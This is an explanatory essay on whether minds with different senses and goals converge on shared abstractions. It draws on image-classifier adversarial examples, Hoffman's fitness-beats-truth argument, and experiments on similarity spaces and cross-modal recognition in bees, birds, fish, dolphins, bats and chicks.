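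Some abstractions require more common ground than others. In the post's thought experiment, aliens who live under the same physics as humans discover arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. If they are also about the size of people and act in similar surroundings, they may have categories like "liquid", "container" and "obstacle". They would probably need to study the Earth or learn from human data to arrive at "chair" or "money". According to the post, sensors also matter, so a learner that relies on sonar should form different abstractions from one that relies on vision.

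### Agreement that breaks under pressure

The post's main evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that assign labels to pictures. They mostly agree with people about which ordinary photographs show an apple. But someone who knows how a classifier works can compute a tiny change to one of those photographs that makes the network confidently label it a toaster, while a person still sees an apple with some faint noise. The network's concept of an apple therefore differs from the human one.

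Fort and colleagues, whose work the post describes, trained classifiers on several copies of each picture at different resolutions and required the answers to stay consistent. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. One attack turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. Another turned a cloud into a mountain by drawing a dark outline and using the cloud's white areas as snow.

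The post concludes that a network can learn human-like concepts of elephants and mountains from internet photographs, but only if it also has some constraint that keeps its answers stable across scales. Convergence here therefore depends on the network's design as well as its data. Alignment scores computed on ordinary photographs could also be misleading, because a person and a classifier could score high even if a small, deliberate change to the images would lead them to different answers.

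A defender of the Platonic view can attribute the same improvement to training that reflects reality more fully. An elephant remains an elephant whether it is near or far away, so the added constraint taught the networks something true about the world. The experiment does not separate this explanation from the one in the post, because scale invariance is both a fact about objects and a constraint on human vision.

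### Whether convergence reveals the world

According to the Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis, learners under similar pressures use the same summaries. This is weaker than Wentworth's claim that many minds share natural abstractions, because it covers only such learners and does not imply that the world itself supplies the summaries. Most evidence for natural abstractions therefore supports the weaker hypothesis too, but agreement among similar learners does not show that their abstractions come from the world.

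One reader replied that the post had not explained how abstractions shared by similar learners could differ from abstractions that the world supplies. The reader argued that the pressures that matter are the need to predict well and the need to save time and memory, which nearly every learner faces, and that agents with different senses should still share many abstractions, though each might have some of its own. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, an earlier post, had used the same animals to make a more optimistic argument. It imagined alien scientists who know nothing of Earth's physics and have only digital models of its animals and some of their evolutionary history. By studying convergent evolution, they could probably work out a fair amount about the physical laws and the environment. If so, convergence does carry information about the world, though it carries more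 when the converging animals differ in most other ways.

Another exchange under the 2026 post returned to the problem of similarity that Quine raised. A commenter pointed out that things can cluster in one space and not in another. Colours that are close together when described by their red, green and blue components may be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Two minds might therefore form the same groups only because they happen to use similar spaces. The reply was that natural abstractions don't depend on such a space. If dots come from two overlapping sources and someone smoothly warps the page, the visible clusters may disappear, but the statistical fact that there were two sources remains in the data. This argument holds for any change of description that loses no information. A change of senses usually loses some, so the argument is less useful for comparing a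 bat with a bee than for comparing two encodings of the same colours.

The post is concerned with ethics in AI systems. Some people believe Claude Opus 3, a language model from Anthropic, has learned a fairly general concept of goodness. If that concept is natural in the strong sense, it should hold up when people rely on it heavily or train the model further. If it is merely convergent, it may match the human concept in ordinary situations but fail under strong optimisation, as the classifiers' concept of an apple does. The post leaves open which is true.

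### Removing an abstraction by changing the sensor

Alfred Harwood goes further in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), attributing nearly all convergence to similarities between the learners rather than to the world. If two systems have the same goals and explore the same place, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, the first may form the abstraction "blue" but the second will not. Harwood suspects that for any abstraction, one could design a sensor that prevents a system from forming it.

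He makes a similar argument about goals, using a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels. A player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip any pixel between black and white. Player A scores for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Player B scores for white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the central four-by-four square. If both must use short programs, A will probably develop the abstractions "top half" and "bottom half", and B "edge" and "middle", even though they have the same sensors and the same world. With unlimited memory, either player could do without abstractions and list the right action for each pixel.

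Harwood concludes that the natural abstraction hypothesis needs similar sensors, similar environments, similar pressures and physical limits, and similar goals. With all four conditions, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical abstractions.

Defenders of the hypothesis answered him in several ways:

- *Capability can make up for different sensors.* People cannot see ultraviolet, infrared or radio waves, but all three became useful concepts for them as their abilities grew.
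- *General goals lead to the same abstractions.* A system could in principle simulate every particle instead, but at enormous cost. Reasoning that is both cheap and correct uses natural abstractions, whatever the goal, provided that the goal requires broad competence.
- *Other agents are part of the world.* If A and B play on the same board, A has to predict B's moves and will learn "edge" and "middle" as well.
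- *People can learn through other senses.* Deaf-blind people can use the abstractions that everyone else uses, and some have learned to follow speech by feeling a speaker's face.

The reply about capability is the most important of these, although accepting it means granting part of Harwood's argument. People learned about radio waves by building receivers, and so by changing their sensors. The example shows that a capable learner with a general interest in prediction has reason to seek information that its body does not supply, which no bee has done. The case of deaf-blind people is weaker evidence about unlike minds, since they share a human body and often learn from people who can see and hear.

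Harwood's argument also proves less than its title suggests. It shows that someone could build a system without any given abstraction, which is easy to accept, since a system with no sensors would have none. It is more useful to measure how much has to change before an abstraction disappears. Removing colour from a camera is enough to remove "blue", but removing "solid obstacle" would require blocking light, echoes and touch, and perhaps stopping the system from moving. Harwood discusses a related proposal from Alex Altair that small changes to a system's goals would alter its abstractions only slightly, and that replacing them would take very large changes. He knew of no work that had made this precise.

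### Hoffman's claim that fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman makes the most radical version of the case, arguing that natural selection favours useful perceptions, which generally do not resemble reality at all. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where icons help people manage their files while hiding the circuits. He counts even space, time and the shapes of objects as part of this desktop.

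The standard view in vision science, as Geisler and Diehl put it in a passage quoted in *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, is that estimates "nearer the truth have greater utility than those that are wide of the mark". Hoffman and Singh (2012) reply that fitness depends on the organism, its state and its action, as well as on the world. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* gives the example of eucalyptus leaves, whose payoff differs between organisms, and even for one organism at different times. A hungry koala can live on them, unlike a hungry person. Selection acts only on the payoff, so it does not directly favour an accurate picture of the leaf.

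In *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, Hoffman, Singh and Mark used evolutionary games to test whether evolution favors accurate perception. In these games, simulated organisms use competing strategies to gather resources, and the strategies that gather more become more common in the next generation. Strategies tuned to fitness could drive accurate perception to extinction.

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, turned this into a theorem. In their model, two organisms each choose between territories using uncertain sensory information. The "truth" strategy estimates the most probable state of each territory and picks the one whose estimated state has the higher payoff. The "fitness-only" strategy skips the estimate and picks the territory with the higher expected payoff.

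Suppose one territory looks green and another brown, and what matters is the amount of water:

| Appearance | Possible state | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Moderate water | 0.4 | 6 |
| Green | Drought | 0.3 | 0 |
| Green | Flood | 0.3 | 0 |
| Brown | Fairly little water | 0.6 | 5 |
| Brown | Very little water | 0.4 | 4 |

An organism using the truth strategy concludes that the green territory has moderate water, worth 6, and the brown one fairly little, worth 5, so it chooses green and earns 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 on average. An organism using the fitness-only strategy compares the average payoffs, 2.4 for green and 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 for brown, and chooses brown. According to *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, the fitness-only strategy does consistently better, and its dominance increases with the number of perceptions an organism can have.

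The result is correct for these strategies, but it depends on how the game defines truth. The truth strategy loses because it acts on one best guess and ignores how uncertain that guess is. An organism that kept all the probabilities in the table could calculate both averages and would also choose brown. It would also know more about the territories than the fitness-only organism needs to. The theorem is thus a good argument against acting on the single most probable state, but a much weaker one against representing the world accurately.

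Another objection is that Hoffman's argument undermines itself, since evolutionary theory takes DNA and bodies to be real. *Objects of consciousness* answers that the core of the theory is an abstract procedure of variation, selection and retention, which does not depend on any particular physical objects. A further objection is that perceived brightness rises regularly with the physical intensity of light, so perception must track something real. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* responds that people read their instruments with the same senses and describe the results in the same concepts, so the regularity connects two human measurements. But that response would apply to any measurement, so no experiment could count against Hoffman's view of reality.

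But his view has testable consequences for similarity spaces. If perception follows payoffs, an animal should treat two things as alike when they are worth the same to it, even if they are physically very different. Species with different needs should then disagree about which objects are alike, even when both can sense the objects well.

### What happens when goals multiply

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) challenges the assumption of a single, fixed payoff. An animal switches between many goals, but its perception does not change to suit each one. A stream looks the same to a walker before and after she drinks. In the paper's evolutionary simulations, organisms with many changing goals did better with accurate perception.

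A small example shows why. Suppose a pond can have five water levels, and an animal uses it both as a place to settle and as a place to catch fish:

| Water level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for settling | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Payoff for fishing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If the animal only ever settles, its similarity space can put level 1, the driest, and level 5, the wettest, in the same place without any loss, and likewise levels 2 and 4. If it also fishes, confusing levels 1 and 5 leads it to choose badly, because level 5 is the best for fishing and level 1 the worst. No two levels have the same payoff for both goals, so the animal needs to tell all five apart, unless it perceives the pond one way when it settles and another when it fishes.

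Huh and colleagues make a closely related argument about networks, with many tasks in place of an animal's goals. By this reasoning, Hoffman's conclusion applies best to specialists such as ticks, and Huh and colleagues also exempt specialists from their argument.

The answer to Hoffman also has limits. An animal with many goals can still do without a distinction that affects none of them, and a person's goals differ from a bee's. An animal could also tell all five water levels apart without representing the distances between them correctly. Berke and colleagues therefore give a good reason to expect versatile animals to represent accurately what they can sense and use, but they do not show that two versatile species will have the same similarity space.

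### Where the two views predict different results

Both views expect bats and people to recognise solid obstacles, and both expect bees and people to differ over ultraviolet, so neither finding can decide between them. The most informative comparisons involve systems that have access to the same information but differ in some other way, or systems whose sensors and data lie far from human ones. In the following cases the predictions diverge:

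| Observation | If the structure of the world drives convergence | If overlapping constraints drive convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with different sensors grow larger and learn more tasks | Agreement keeps rising towards the limit that their shared information allows | Agreement levels off sooner, wherever goals, bodies or designs still differ |
| Networks learn from echoes, smells or other data far from human experience | They align with image and text models on objects and places | They form separate clusters |
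| Distantly related species sort things that all of them can sense | They use similar categories even if their ways of life differ | They use similar categories only where their needs overlap |
| Capable systems receive the same information but have different goals or bodies | Their differences are small and shrink as their tasks multiply | Their differences are systematic, lasting and useful to each system |
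| Researchers compare distances within a category | Fine structure converges as the learners improve | Coarse structure may match, while fine structure follows each learner's needs |
| Researchers make small adversarial changes to images | Networks respond more like people as they become more capable | Networks respond like people only when they have the relevant human-like constraints |

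## How far similarity spaces differ between species

Bees, birds and people differ in which things they treat as alike, and the dispute is over how many of these differences would disappear if the learners improved. That depends on the source of each difference. Practice can change how a listener weighs two features of a sound, for example, but it cannot add a missing receptor to the eye.

### How experimenters infer an animal's similarity space

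Experimenters can infer how similar two stimuli, such as smells, seem to an animal from *generalisation*, its tendency to respond to a new stimulus as it learned to respond to an old one. They train the animal on one stimulus, present others without a reward, and count how often it responds to each.

*Perceptual and Neural Olfactory Similarity in Honeybees* (Guerrieri, Schubert and colleagues, 2005) measured how similar 16 odours seem to honeybees, using 2,048 bees. A hungry bee extends its proboscis, or tongue, when sugar solution touches its antennae. If an odour comes just before the sugar a few times, the odour alone produces the response. Each bee learned one odour in three such pairings and then smelled four test odours. The odours were primary alcohols, secondary alcohols, aldehydes and ketones with six to nine carbon atoms.

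The researchers recorded the percentage of bees that responded to each test odour in a 16-by-16 table, using only the 1,457 bees that had learned their odour by the third pairing. Bees that had learned a nine-carbon odour responded in 67 per cent of tests with nine-carbon odours, 53 per cent with eight carbons, 31 per cent with seven and 23 per cent with six.

The table gives each odour *a* a profile of 16 percentages, $r_{a1}$ to $r_{a16}$. The distance between two odours is the distance between their profiles:

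$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{16} (r_{ai} - r_{bi})^2}$$

Three dimensions accounted for about 75 per cent of the differences among the odours. One followed the number of carbon atoms, and the other two mostly followed chemical class. The distances between odours also correlated at 0.54 with the distances between activity patterns in the antennal lobe, the first smell centre of the bee's brain.

Free-flying bees can learn to tell all 16 odours apart, so the table behind these distances records which odours a bee treats as equivalent, not which ones it confuses. Responses also depended on which odour was used for training and which for testing. Bees trained on other odours often responded to hexanal, an aldehyde, but bees trained on hexanal seldom responded to anything except other aldehydes. A distance is the same in both directions, so converting the table into a space discards this asymmetry,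 although most of the odours showed little of it.

Guerrieri and colleagues cite studies in which carbon number and chemical class affected how moths, cockroaches, rats, squirrel monkeys and people responded to odours, as in bees. These results suggest that the species' similarity spaces share some coarse structure, but the studies used different tasks, so they cannot show whether finer distances between odours also match.

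### A colour with different neighbours for birds and people

People have three types of cone, the retinal cells that make colour vision possible. Birds have four, including one that responds to ultraviolet or violet light. Stoddard, Eyster and colleagues (2020), in *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors*, tested what the fourth cone adds by mixing ultraviolet, blue, green and red light in tubes beside outdoor feeders in Colorado. One colour marked a saucer of sugar solution and another a saucer of water about a metre away. An observer noted which saucer each hummingbird visited first, and the researchers regularly swapped the two so that birds could not rely on location.

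One of their lights was 72 per cent ultraviolet and 26 per cent red. A person receives only the red part, so the mixture matches pure red in hue. For a hummingbird, its place depends on how strongly it excites each type of cone relative to the others. A simplified calculation treats the two percentages as shares of that excitation and places the lights on a line from pure ultraviolet at 0 to pure red at 1:

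| Light | Position for a hummingbird | Nearest light for a hummingbird | Appearance to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraviolet | 0 | 72% ultraviolet mixture | Dark or nearly so |
| 72% ultraviolet, 26% red | 0.27 | Ultraviolet | Red |
| 25% ultraviolet, 72% red | 0.74 | Red | Red |
| Red | 1 | 25% ultraviolet mixture | Red |

The first mixture's nearest neighbour is red for a person and ultraviolet for a hummingbird. Stoddard and colleagues used a more detailed model, based on predicted cone sensitivities, which also puts this mixture closer to ultraviolet than to red.

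The birds could tell the mixture from both. Across all the experiments with such colours, experienced birds had an average estimated probability of 0.83 of choosing the rewarded light. When the two lights were identical, the probability was 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Birds also distinguished a mixture of 75 per cent ultraviolet and 22 per cent red from one of 23 per cent ultraviolet and 71 per cent red. A person would see the first as a dim red and the second as a bright red.

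This is strong evidence that hummingbirds see a difference that people miss, but the nearest neighbours in the table come from a model. Birds did better as the modelled distance grew along the line from ultraviolet to green, but not clearly so along the line from ultraviolet to red. A direct test would be to reward birds at the mixture and then let them choose between pure ultraviolet and pure red.

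Bees and people also see red flowers differently. *Bees, flowers and UV* (Lunau, Camargo and Ren, 2025) reports that most red flowers pollinated by bees reflect ultraviolet, while those pollinated by birds often absorb it. Two red flowers that look the same to a person may therefore look different to a bee, one ultraviolet and the other close to black. Lunau and colleagues warn against imagining the bee's view as a human view with an ultraviolet signal added, because bees combine ultraviolet with two other inputs to see a single colour.

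Bees share some human colour groups. *Anemone coronaria* has red, white and purple-blue flowers, and *Flower Colour Polymorphism, Pollination Modes, Breeding System and Gene Flow* places all three in a standard model of bee colour space, at average distances of 0.26, 0.27 and 0.29 from each other. *Different effects of reward value and saliency during bumblebee visual search* reports that bees easily distinguish colours more than 0.1 apart. Bees should therefore see three colours of anemone, as people do, but the distances are so similar that none of the three has a clear nearest neighbour.

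### Sounds that both species can hear

Finches and people can disagree about how similar sounds are even when both hear the relevant differences. In *Divergent processing strategies for auditory sequence recognition in humans and zebra finches*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 23 zebra finches and 272 people nearly the same task. Each learned to respond one way to a sequence of five tones (A) and another way to the same sequence played backwards (B). The birds pecked sensors for food, and the people clicked buttons on a screen.

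Both the pitch and the *formant*, a peak in the sound's spectrum of the kind that distinguishes vowels, changed from tone to tone. After training, the researchers played a new sequence that combined the formant pattern of A with the pitch pattern of B. People mostly followed pitch and classified it as B. The finches' choices were close to chance, which suggests that the new sequence sounded about equally similar to A and B to them.

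Other changes to the sequences produced the same contrast. When the researchers removed the formant pattern, people classified the sequences about as well as before, but every change to either feature made the finches' responses less consistent. The finches' average could also be near chance because some birds followed pitch and others followed formants, so distances for individual birds would be stronger evidence. The people had also heard music all their lives, so the experiment does not show how much of their preference for pitch is inborn.

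Species may also differ in whether they hear notes an octave apart as similar. People do, but *Searching for the origins of musicality across species* describes the evidence for this in other animals as limited and controversial. Speech sounds, however, provide some evidence of similarity between species. *Categorical Auditory Working Memory in Crows* cites experiments in which budgerigars divided a continuous range of sounds from "ba" to "pa" near the point where people do.

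### A sense that people lack

*Gnathonemus petersii*, an African fish, produces weak electric pulses from an organ near its tail. Nearby objects distort the electric field, and receptors in the skin detect the distortion. According to *Electrosensory capture during multisensory discrimination of nearby objects*, the fish uses this to learn an object's shape, size, location, electrical resistance and capacitance (the ability to store charge). *Fish Geometry and Electric Organ Discharge Determine Functional Organization* explains that an object with capacitance changes the pulse's waveform at the skin, an effect researchers call "electric colour".

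Experimenters can study this sense much as they study smell in bees. *Collective Sensing in Electric Fish* describes a set-up in which fish received food for entering a chamber behind an object with resistance, and an unpleasant sound or vibration for entering one behind an object with capacitance. Researchers could test trained fish on objects with intermediate properties, use the results to build a table of distances, and compare it with a person's table for the same objects.

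A person can see shape, size and location, so the two tables could be compared in detail on those properties. If objects differ only in capacitance, every distance in the person's table is zero, so there is no human ordering to compare with the fish's. A person could rank the objects using a meter, but the comparison would then be between the fish and the meter.

Keeley (2013), in *Nonhuman Animal Senses*, asks whether one theory should cover both human and animal senses. One reason for doubt is that accounts of human senses often rely on people's reports of their experience. Comparing distances in similarity spaces doesn't require such reports, but experimenters still need to know which property to vary. For example, biologists once proposed that the star-nosed mole's fleshy nose detected electricity or chemicals, but it turned out to be an organ of touch. Magnetic senses are even harder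 to compare because, as Keeley notes, scientists have struggled to identify the mechanism in many animals. Without a known receptor, they cannot model distances as they do for colour.

### Three sources of difference

Some species never receive information that others do. The parts of a bird's eye in front of the retina may block ultraviolet light before it reaches the cones. In the models in *Ultraviolet vision in birds*, a bird with such eyes and a violet-tuned pigment could not detect differences in light intensity at wavelengths below 361 nanometres, while a bird with clearer eyes and an ultraviolet-tuned pigment could detect them down to 320. If an animal's eyes send its brain the same signal for two petals, a larger brain would not help it tell them apart. More experience could help it guess the missing property from one that tends to accompany it, such as petal shape, but not if the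 two flowers match in everything else it can sense.

The finches and people received the same two features of each sound, pitch and formants, but relied on them to different degrees. Experience can alter these weights. People with musical training made more use of formants when pitch was uninformative, yet even professional musicians relied mainly on pitch when it was available. Some weights are present before any learning. In the experiments that Lunau and colleagues review, inexperienced bumblebees landed on the parts of a flower with the purest colour, whatever the hue, while inexperienced hoverflies extended their mouthparts only towards yellow areas that absorbed ultraviolet. More data would narrow these differences only if the neglected feature helped the animal do something it needed to do. A larger brain might make it easier to use both features, but would not by itself make the animal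 rely on them equally.

**Different learned consequences.** Stoddard and colleagues rewarded hummingbirds at red lights in one experiment and at green lights in another, and the birds learned both rules. Birds trained on opposite rules would sort the lights in opposite ways even with identical eyes. This difference is the easiest of the three to remove, since giving all the birds the same experience would remove it. Between species, however, more experience can increase the difference, because the same flower may feed one animal but not another.

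Even with the larger brain that Bosch and colleagues imagine, a bee would therefore still be unable to distinguish many shades of red. Its weights and learned groups might become more like a person's, but only if it also had more of a person's needs. The Platonic hypothesis already allows for missing information, so its prediction of growing agreement is about weights and learned groups.

### Whether one space is a stretched copy of another

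A defender of convergence could reply that many of these differences are superficial. Perhaps animals share one underlying arrangement and differ only in how far some of its dimensions are stretched, or in how they respond to the same places in it. The experiment with two lights and opposite rewards fits this reply well, since the birds could learn either rule without any change in how similar the lights looked.

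Stretching can also explain the main result with finches and people. Let $w_p$ be the distance between the two pitch patterns and $w_f$ the distance between the two formant patterns. The new sequence differs from A only in pitch and from B only in formants, so it lies $w_p$ from A and $w_f$ from B. If these distances are equal, the sequence is equally close to A and B, as it seemed to be for the finches. If $w_p$ is larger, the sequence is closer to B, as it was for the people. To test this, researchers could use some sounds to estimate how heavily each species weights pitch and formants, then use those weights to predict its choices among other sounds.

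Stretching the pitch and formant dimensions separately cannot produce the musicians' responses, because it never makes a rise in one count as a rise in the other. In one version of the experiment, pitch fell and formants rose in sequence A, while pitch rose and formants fell in sequence B. The researchers then held pitch constant and kept only A's rising formants. A listener who had learned the formant pattern should have answered A, but people with musical experience tended to answer B, the sequence in which pitch had risen. Ning and colleagues conclude that these listeners transferred the direction of the change from pitch to formants. They found no sign of this in the finches.

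Colour allows a stricter test, because some lights look the same to a person but different to a hummingbird. These lights share a single point in the human colour space but occupy separate points in the bird's. Stretching cannot separate points that coincide, so the bird's space is not a stretched copy of the human one. The human space could still be a flattened copy of the bird's, with one dimension missing.

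The colour similarity spaces of bees and people each contain distinctions that the other lacks, so neither is a flattened version of the other. Bees can distinguish some red flowers that look the same to people, and people easily distinguish a red flower that absorbs ultraviolet from a black one, which a bee may hardly be able to do. Both spaces are reductions of the full spectrum of reflected light. *FReD* (Arnold, Faruq and colleagues, 2010) describes a database that records a flower's reflectance at every nanometre from 300 to 700, which makes 401 numbers, and a bee's eye reduces them to three receptor signals. Bees and people share the spectrum as a source, but it is a property of the flower and the light, and neither similarity space preserves all of it.

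The idea that a bird's colour space is a stretched copy of a person's is most plausible for colours without ultraviolet. *Distribution of dominant wavelengths predicts jackdaw (Corvus monedula) color discrimination performance* describes birds and people as similar in their ability to perceive colour, but adds that the fourth receptor might also influence how birds see other colours. To test this, researchers could measure how a bird and a person order the same set of colours without ultraviolet. If the orders match after each dimension is rescaled, the fourth receptor has added a dimension to a shared arrangement. If they still differ, the two species have different arrangements even for the colours they both see.

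## Categories that animals share across different senses

A bee and a person who disagree about which flowers look alike may still agree about other things, such as what counts as one object or one place. Allen (2014), in *Umwelt or Umwelten?*, notes that common-sense categories often seem good enough for comparing species, since bats do echolocate insects. But "insect" is the biologist's word, and Allen thinks even two animals of the same species are very unlikely to be coupled to their surroundings in exactly the same way. He argues that for some purposes researchers have to find out how the animals themselves organise what they perceive.

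The most direct test for a category that does not depend on one sense is *cross-modal recognition*, in which an animal learns an object through one sense and then has to pick it out through another. If it succeeds without further training, something it learned about the object must be usable through both senses.

### Shapes and patterns in bumblebees

Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka (2020), in *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses*, trained bumblebees to tell cubes from spheres. They trained 44 bees, according to Science Focus' *When bees can't see, the humble bumble can make do*. One shape held sugar solution and the other held bitter quinine. Some bees learned in the light, where a barrier let them see the objects but not touch them, and others learned by touch in the dark. The researchers then swapped the conditions and measured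 how long the bees explored each shape. Bees in both groups spent more time at the shape that had held sugar.

Solvi and colleagues concluded that bumblebees have internal representations of shape that are independent of any one sense. The bees clearly transferred something about the shapes between touch and sight, but not necessarily the whole shape. A cube has edges and corners and a sphere has none, so a bee that connects the feel of an edge with the sight of one would pass the test without representing a cube.

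In the published data, the bees spent a smaller share of their time at the rewarded shape when tested with the other sense than when tested with the one they had trained with. If sight and touch fed only a single common representation, switching senses should have made little difference. The drop suggests that the bees either translate imperfectly between two representations or store some details only in the sense they learned with.

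Bumblebees can also recognise by sight a pattern they learned by smell. In *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns*, Lawson, Chittka and colleagues (2018) trained bumblebees on artificial flowers whose scent formed either a cross or a circle. The bees then preferred unscented flowers whose visible pattern matched the scent pattern they had learned. Lawson and colleagues compare this to honeybees that learn a rule of sameness with smells and apply it to new visual stimuli. The honeybees' rule is more abstract than a cross or a circle because it concerns a relation between two stimuli, so no particular smell has to resemble a particular colour.

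Bumblebees did not, however, transfer patterns between heat and sight. In *Cross-modal transfer in visual and nonvisual cues in bumblebees*, Harrap, Lawson and colleagues (2019) put heating wire under the lids of artificial flowers to make either a ring around the edge or a bar across the middle about 8 °C warmer than the rest. Twelve bees learned that the ring meant sugar, twelve learned that the bar did, and twelve foraged on flowers without a pattern. All 36 then encountered visible black rings and bars. The trained bees had learned the heat patterns well, but they chose between the visible ones at random, as the untrained bees did. Another 36 bees took part in the reverse experiment, from sight to heat. They tended to favour the warm ring whether they had trained with rewarded rings, rewarded bars or no patterns.

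The failure is surprising because the two kinds of pattern often coincide in nature. Dark parts of a flower absorb more sunlight and become warmer, so a bee that forages outdoors has many chances to learn that dark rings are warm. But the bees in the experiment had never visited a real flower, so the result is evidence against an inborn connection between heat and darkness. It does not show whether experience would create one.

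Harrap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that signals from smell and sight meet in the mushroom bodies, a part of the insect brain involved in memory, while temperature signals may take a different route. The second is that a bee may learn only that a hot edge means sugar, without putting together the whole ring. This is less convincing for bees that learned scent patterns, since they did not need to explore the whole flower to transfer those. Whichever is right, the bees did not form a category of "ring" that covered both senses, even though each sense could distinguish a ring from a bar.

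### Electric fish and dolphins

The weakly electric fish *Gnathonemus petersii* has two senses that differ much more than a bee's sight and touch. In *Cross-modal object recognition and dynamic weighting of sensory inputs in a fish*, Schumacher, Burt de Perera and colleagues (2016) trained fish to tell objects apart with one of these senses and found that they could recognise the objects with the other. According to a University of Bonn press release distributed by idw, a German science news service, the study used ten fish, and the objects were a sphere and a cuboid. One of the researchers says in the release that the different fish behaved almost identically.

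*The Mormyrid Optic Tectum Is a Topographic Interface for Active Electrolocation* explains that the objects had the same volume, so the fish could not have told them apart by size. The researchers also used objects with the same electrical properties as the water, which the fish could not detect with their electric sense, so they had to rely on sight.

The fish's vision cannot resolve anything smaller than about 3 degrees across, or roughly half a centimetre at a distance of 10 centimetres, according to *Electrosensory capture during multisensory discrimination of nearby objects*. Its electric sense works only at close range. Some information about shape still gets through both senses, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict for a useful summary. As with the bees, though, the summary could be as simple as whether the object has corners.

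*Dolphins can immediately recognize complex shapes across the senses* (Pack and Herman, 1996) reports evidence from a bottlenose dolphin tested with many more shapes. The dolphin inspected an object by echolocation or sight and then had to find the same shape with the other sense. The researchers placed the objects for echolocation underwater in a box with an opaque front so that the dolphin could not see them. They showed the visual objects in air, either directly or on a television screen, where echoes could not reveal their shape.

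An earlier experiment had used 16 shapes in eight pairs. Pack and Herman then combined shapes from that set into 25 new pairs and counted only the first two trials with each pair, before the dolphin could learn much from its mistakes. It chose correctly on 49 of 50 trials from echoes to sight and on 44 of 50 from sight to echoes. Guessing would give about 25 correct in each direction. The difference between the two directions could be due to chance.

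The dolphin could hardly have told 25 pairs of shapes apart by a single feature such as corners, so it must have carried a fairly rich description of each shape from one sense to the other. Pack and Herman consider the results strong evidence that echolocation gives a dolphin detailed spatial representations of objects. The main weakness is that the results come from one highly trained animal.

Turning the object makes the task harder because echoes from one object at different angles can differ more than echoes from two different objects. A similarity space based on raw echoes would often place an object closer to a different object than to itself at another angle. Human vision has the same problem, since a mug looks very different from above than from the side. *Recognition of aspect-dependent geometric solids by an echolocating Atlantic bottlenosed dolphin* cites earlier studies suggesting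 that dolphins do not automatically infer an object's structure from its echoes. A dolphin may therefore need experience of an object from several angles before it treats all the echoes as coming from the same thing.

### What bats get from echoes

Egyptian fruit bats use both vision and echolocation, but can transfer only some information from echoes to sight. Danilovich and Yovel (2019), in *Integrating vision and echolocation for navigation and perception in bats*, found that the bats learned an object's three-dimensional shape by vision alone, even when they could also echolocate it. In complete darkness, they could not tell a triangular object from a cylinder. They could still classify some objects by their echoes and turn some of that information into a visual representation.

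The bats also relied more on vision when deciding where to fly and more on echolocation when approaching an obstacle. Obstacles seem like the easiest category for different animals to share, because any flying animal that fails to recognise one gets hurt.

In *Echolocating bats detect but misperceive a multidimensional incongruent acoustic stimulus* (2020), researchers flew bats down a corridor blocked by objects that varied in width and echo strength. The bats flew straight into a large wall with a weak echo. Their calls indicated that they had detected the wall, so they had misinterpreted it.

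A person would have seen the wall that the bat hit, but people walk into clean glass doors, which return a strong echo. Both species have a category that works for tree trunks and cave walls, and both make mistakes with objects that combine cues in unusual ways. Image classifiers make similar mistakes with altered photographs. A collision gives a bat or a person a reason to correct the category, but a classifier gets no such correction unless someone retrains it.

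### Recognition at first sight

Adult bees, fish and dolphins have spent their lives using two senses at once. They could have learned that things that feel angular also look angular, and applied this to the objects in the experiment. In 1688 the philosopher William Molyneux asked whether such experience is necessary. If a person born blind had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, then gained sight, would they know at once by looking which was which?

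Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024), in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, tested a version of this question on chicks that had hatched in darkness. Each chick spent at least 24 hours in the dark with two wooden cubes, which were smooth for some chicks and had steel bolts sticking out a centimetre from their sides for others. Infrared recordings of 34 other chicks showed that they spent about 59 per cent of their time touching the cubes. The researchers then put each chick in a lit arena with one smooth and one bumpy cube behind mesh. Young chicks tend to approach familiar objects, so the test required no food reward.

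Of 103 chicks, 72 approached one of the cubes. Those that had lived with smooth cubes spent 61 per cent of their choice time near the smooth cube, compared with 45 per cent for those that had lived with bumpy cubes. This difference was already present in the first minute of light. Because 45 per cent is close to the 50 per cent expected of a chick with no preference, the evidence is the difference between the groups.

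Chicks therefore seem to hatch with some connection between touch and sight. The experiment does not show that they would pass Molyneux's original test, because both objects were cubes and differed only in their surfaces. A chick could succeed by matching how uneven something feels to how uneven it looks. Versace and colleagues tested only transfer from touch to sight, since chicks explore little in the dark.

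An inborn connection between two senses matters for theories of convergence because it separates two ways the world could align them, individual learning and natural selection. Huh and colleagues describe learners that pick up the world's statistics from their own data. A chick in its first minute of light has no visual data. If its senses already correspond, natural selection must have produced the correspondence over many generations, as Quine supposed for the inborn sense of similarity.

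### Transfer within an animal and agreement between animals

It is tempting to line up the bee, the fish and the dolphin and conclude that all three have the same concept of shape. But each experiment compares two states of one animal. Suppose that touching an object *x* puts a bee in state *t*(*x*) and seeing it puts the bee in state *v*(*x*), after any translation that its brain carries out between the two senses. If *d* is the distance between two states, a bee that learns the sphere by touch and then chooses it by sight satisfies

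$$d\big(t(\text{sphere}), v(\text{sphere})\big) < d\big(t(\text{sphere}), v(\text{cube})\big)$$

Both distances are between states of the bee. A similar inequality holds for the distances between an electric fish's states, but neither result relates the bee's distances to the fish's.

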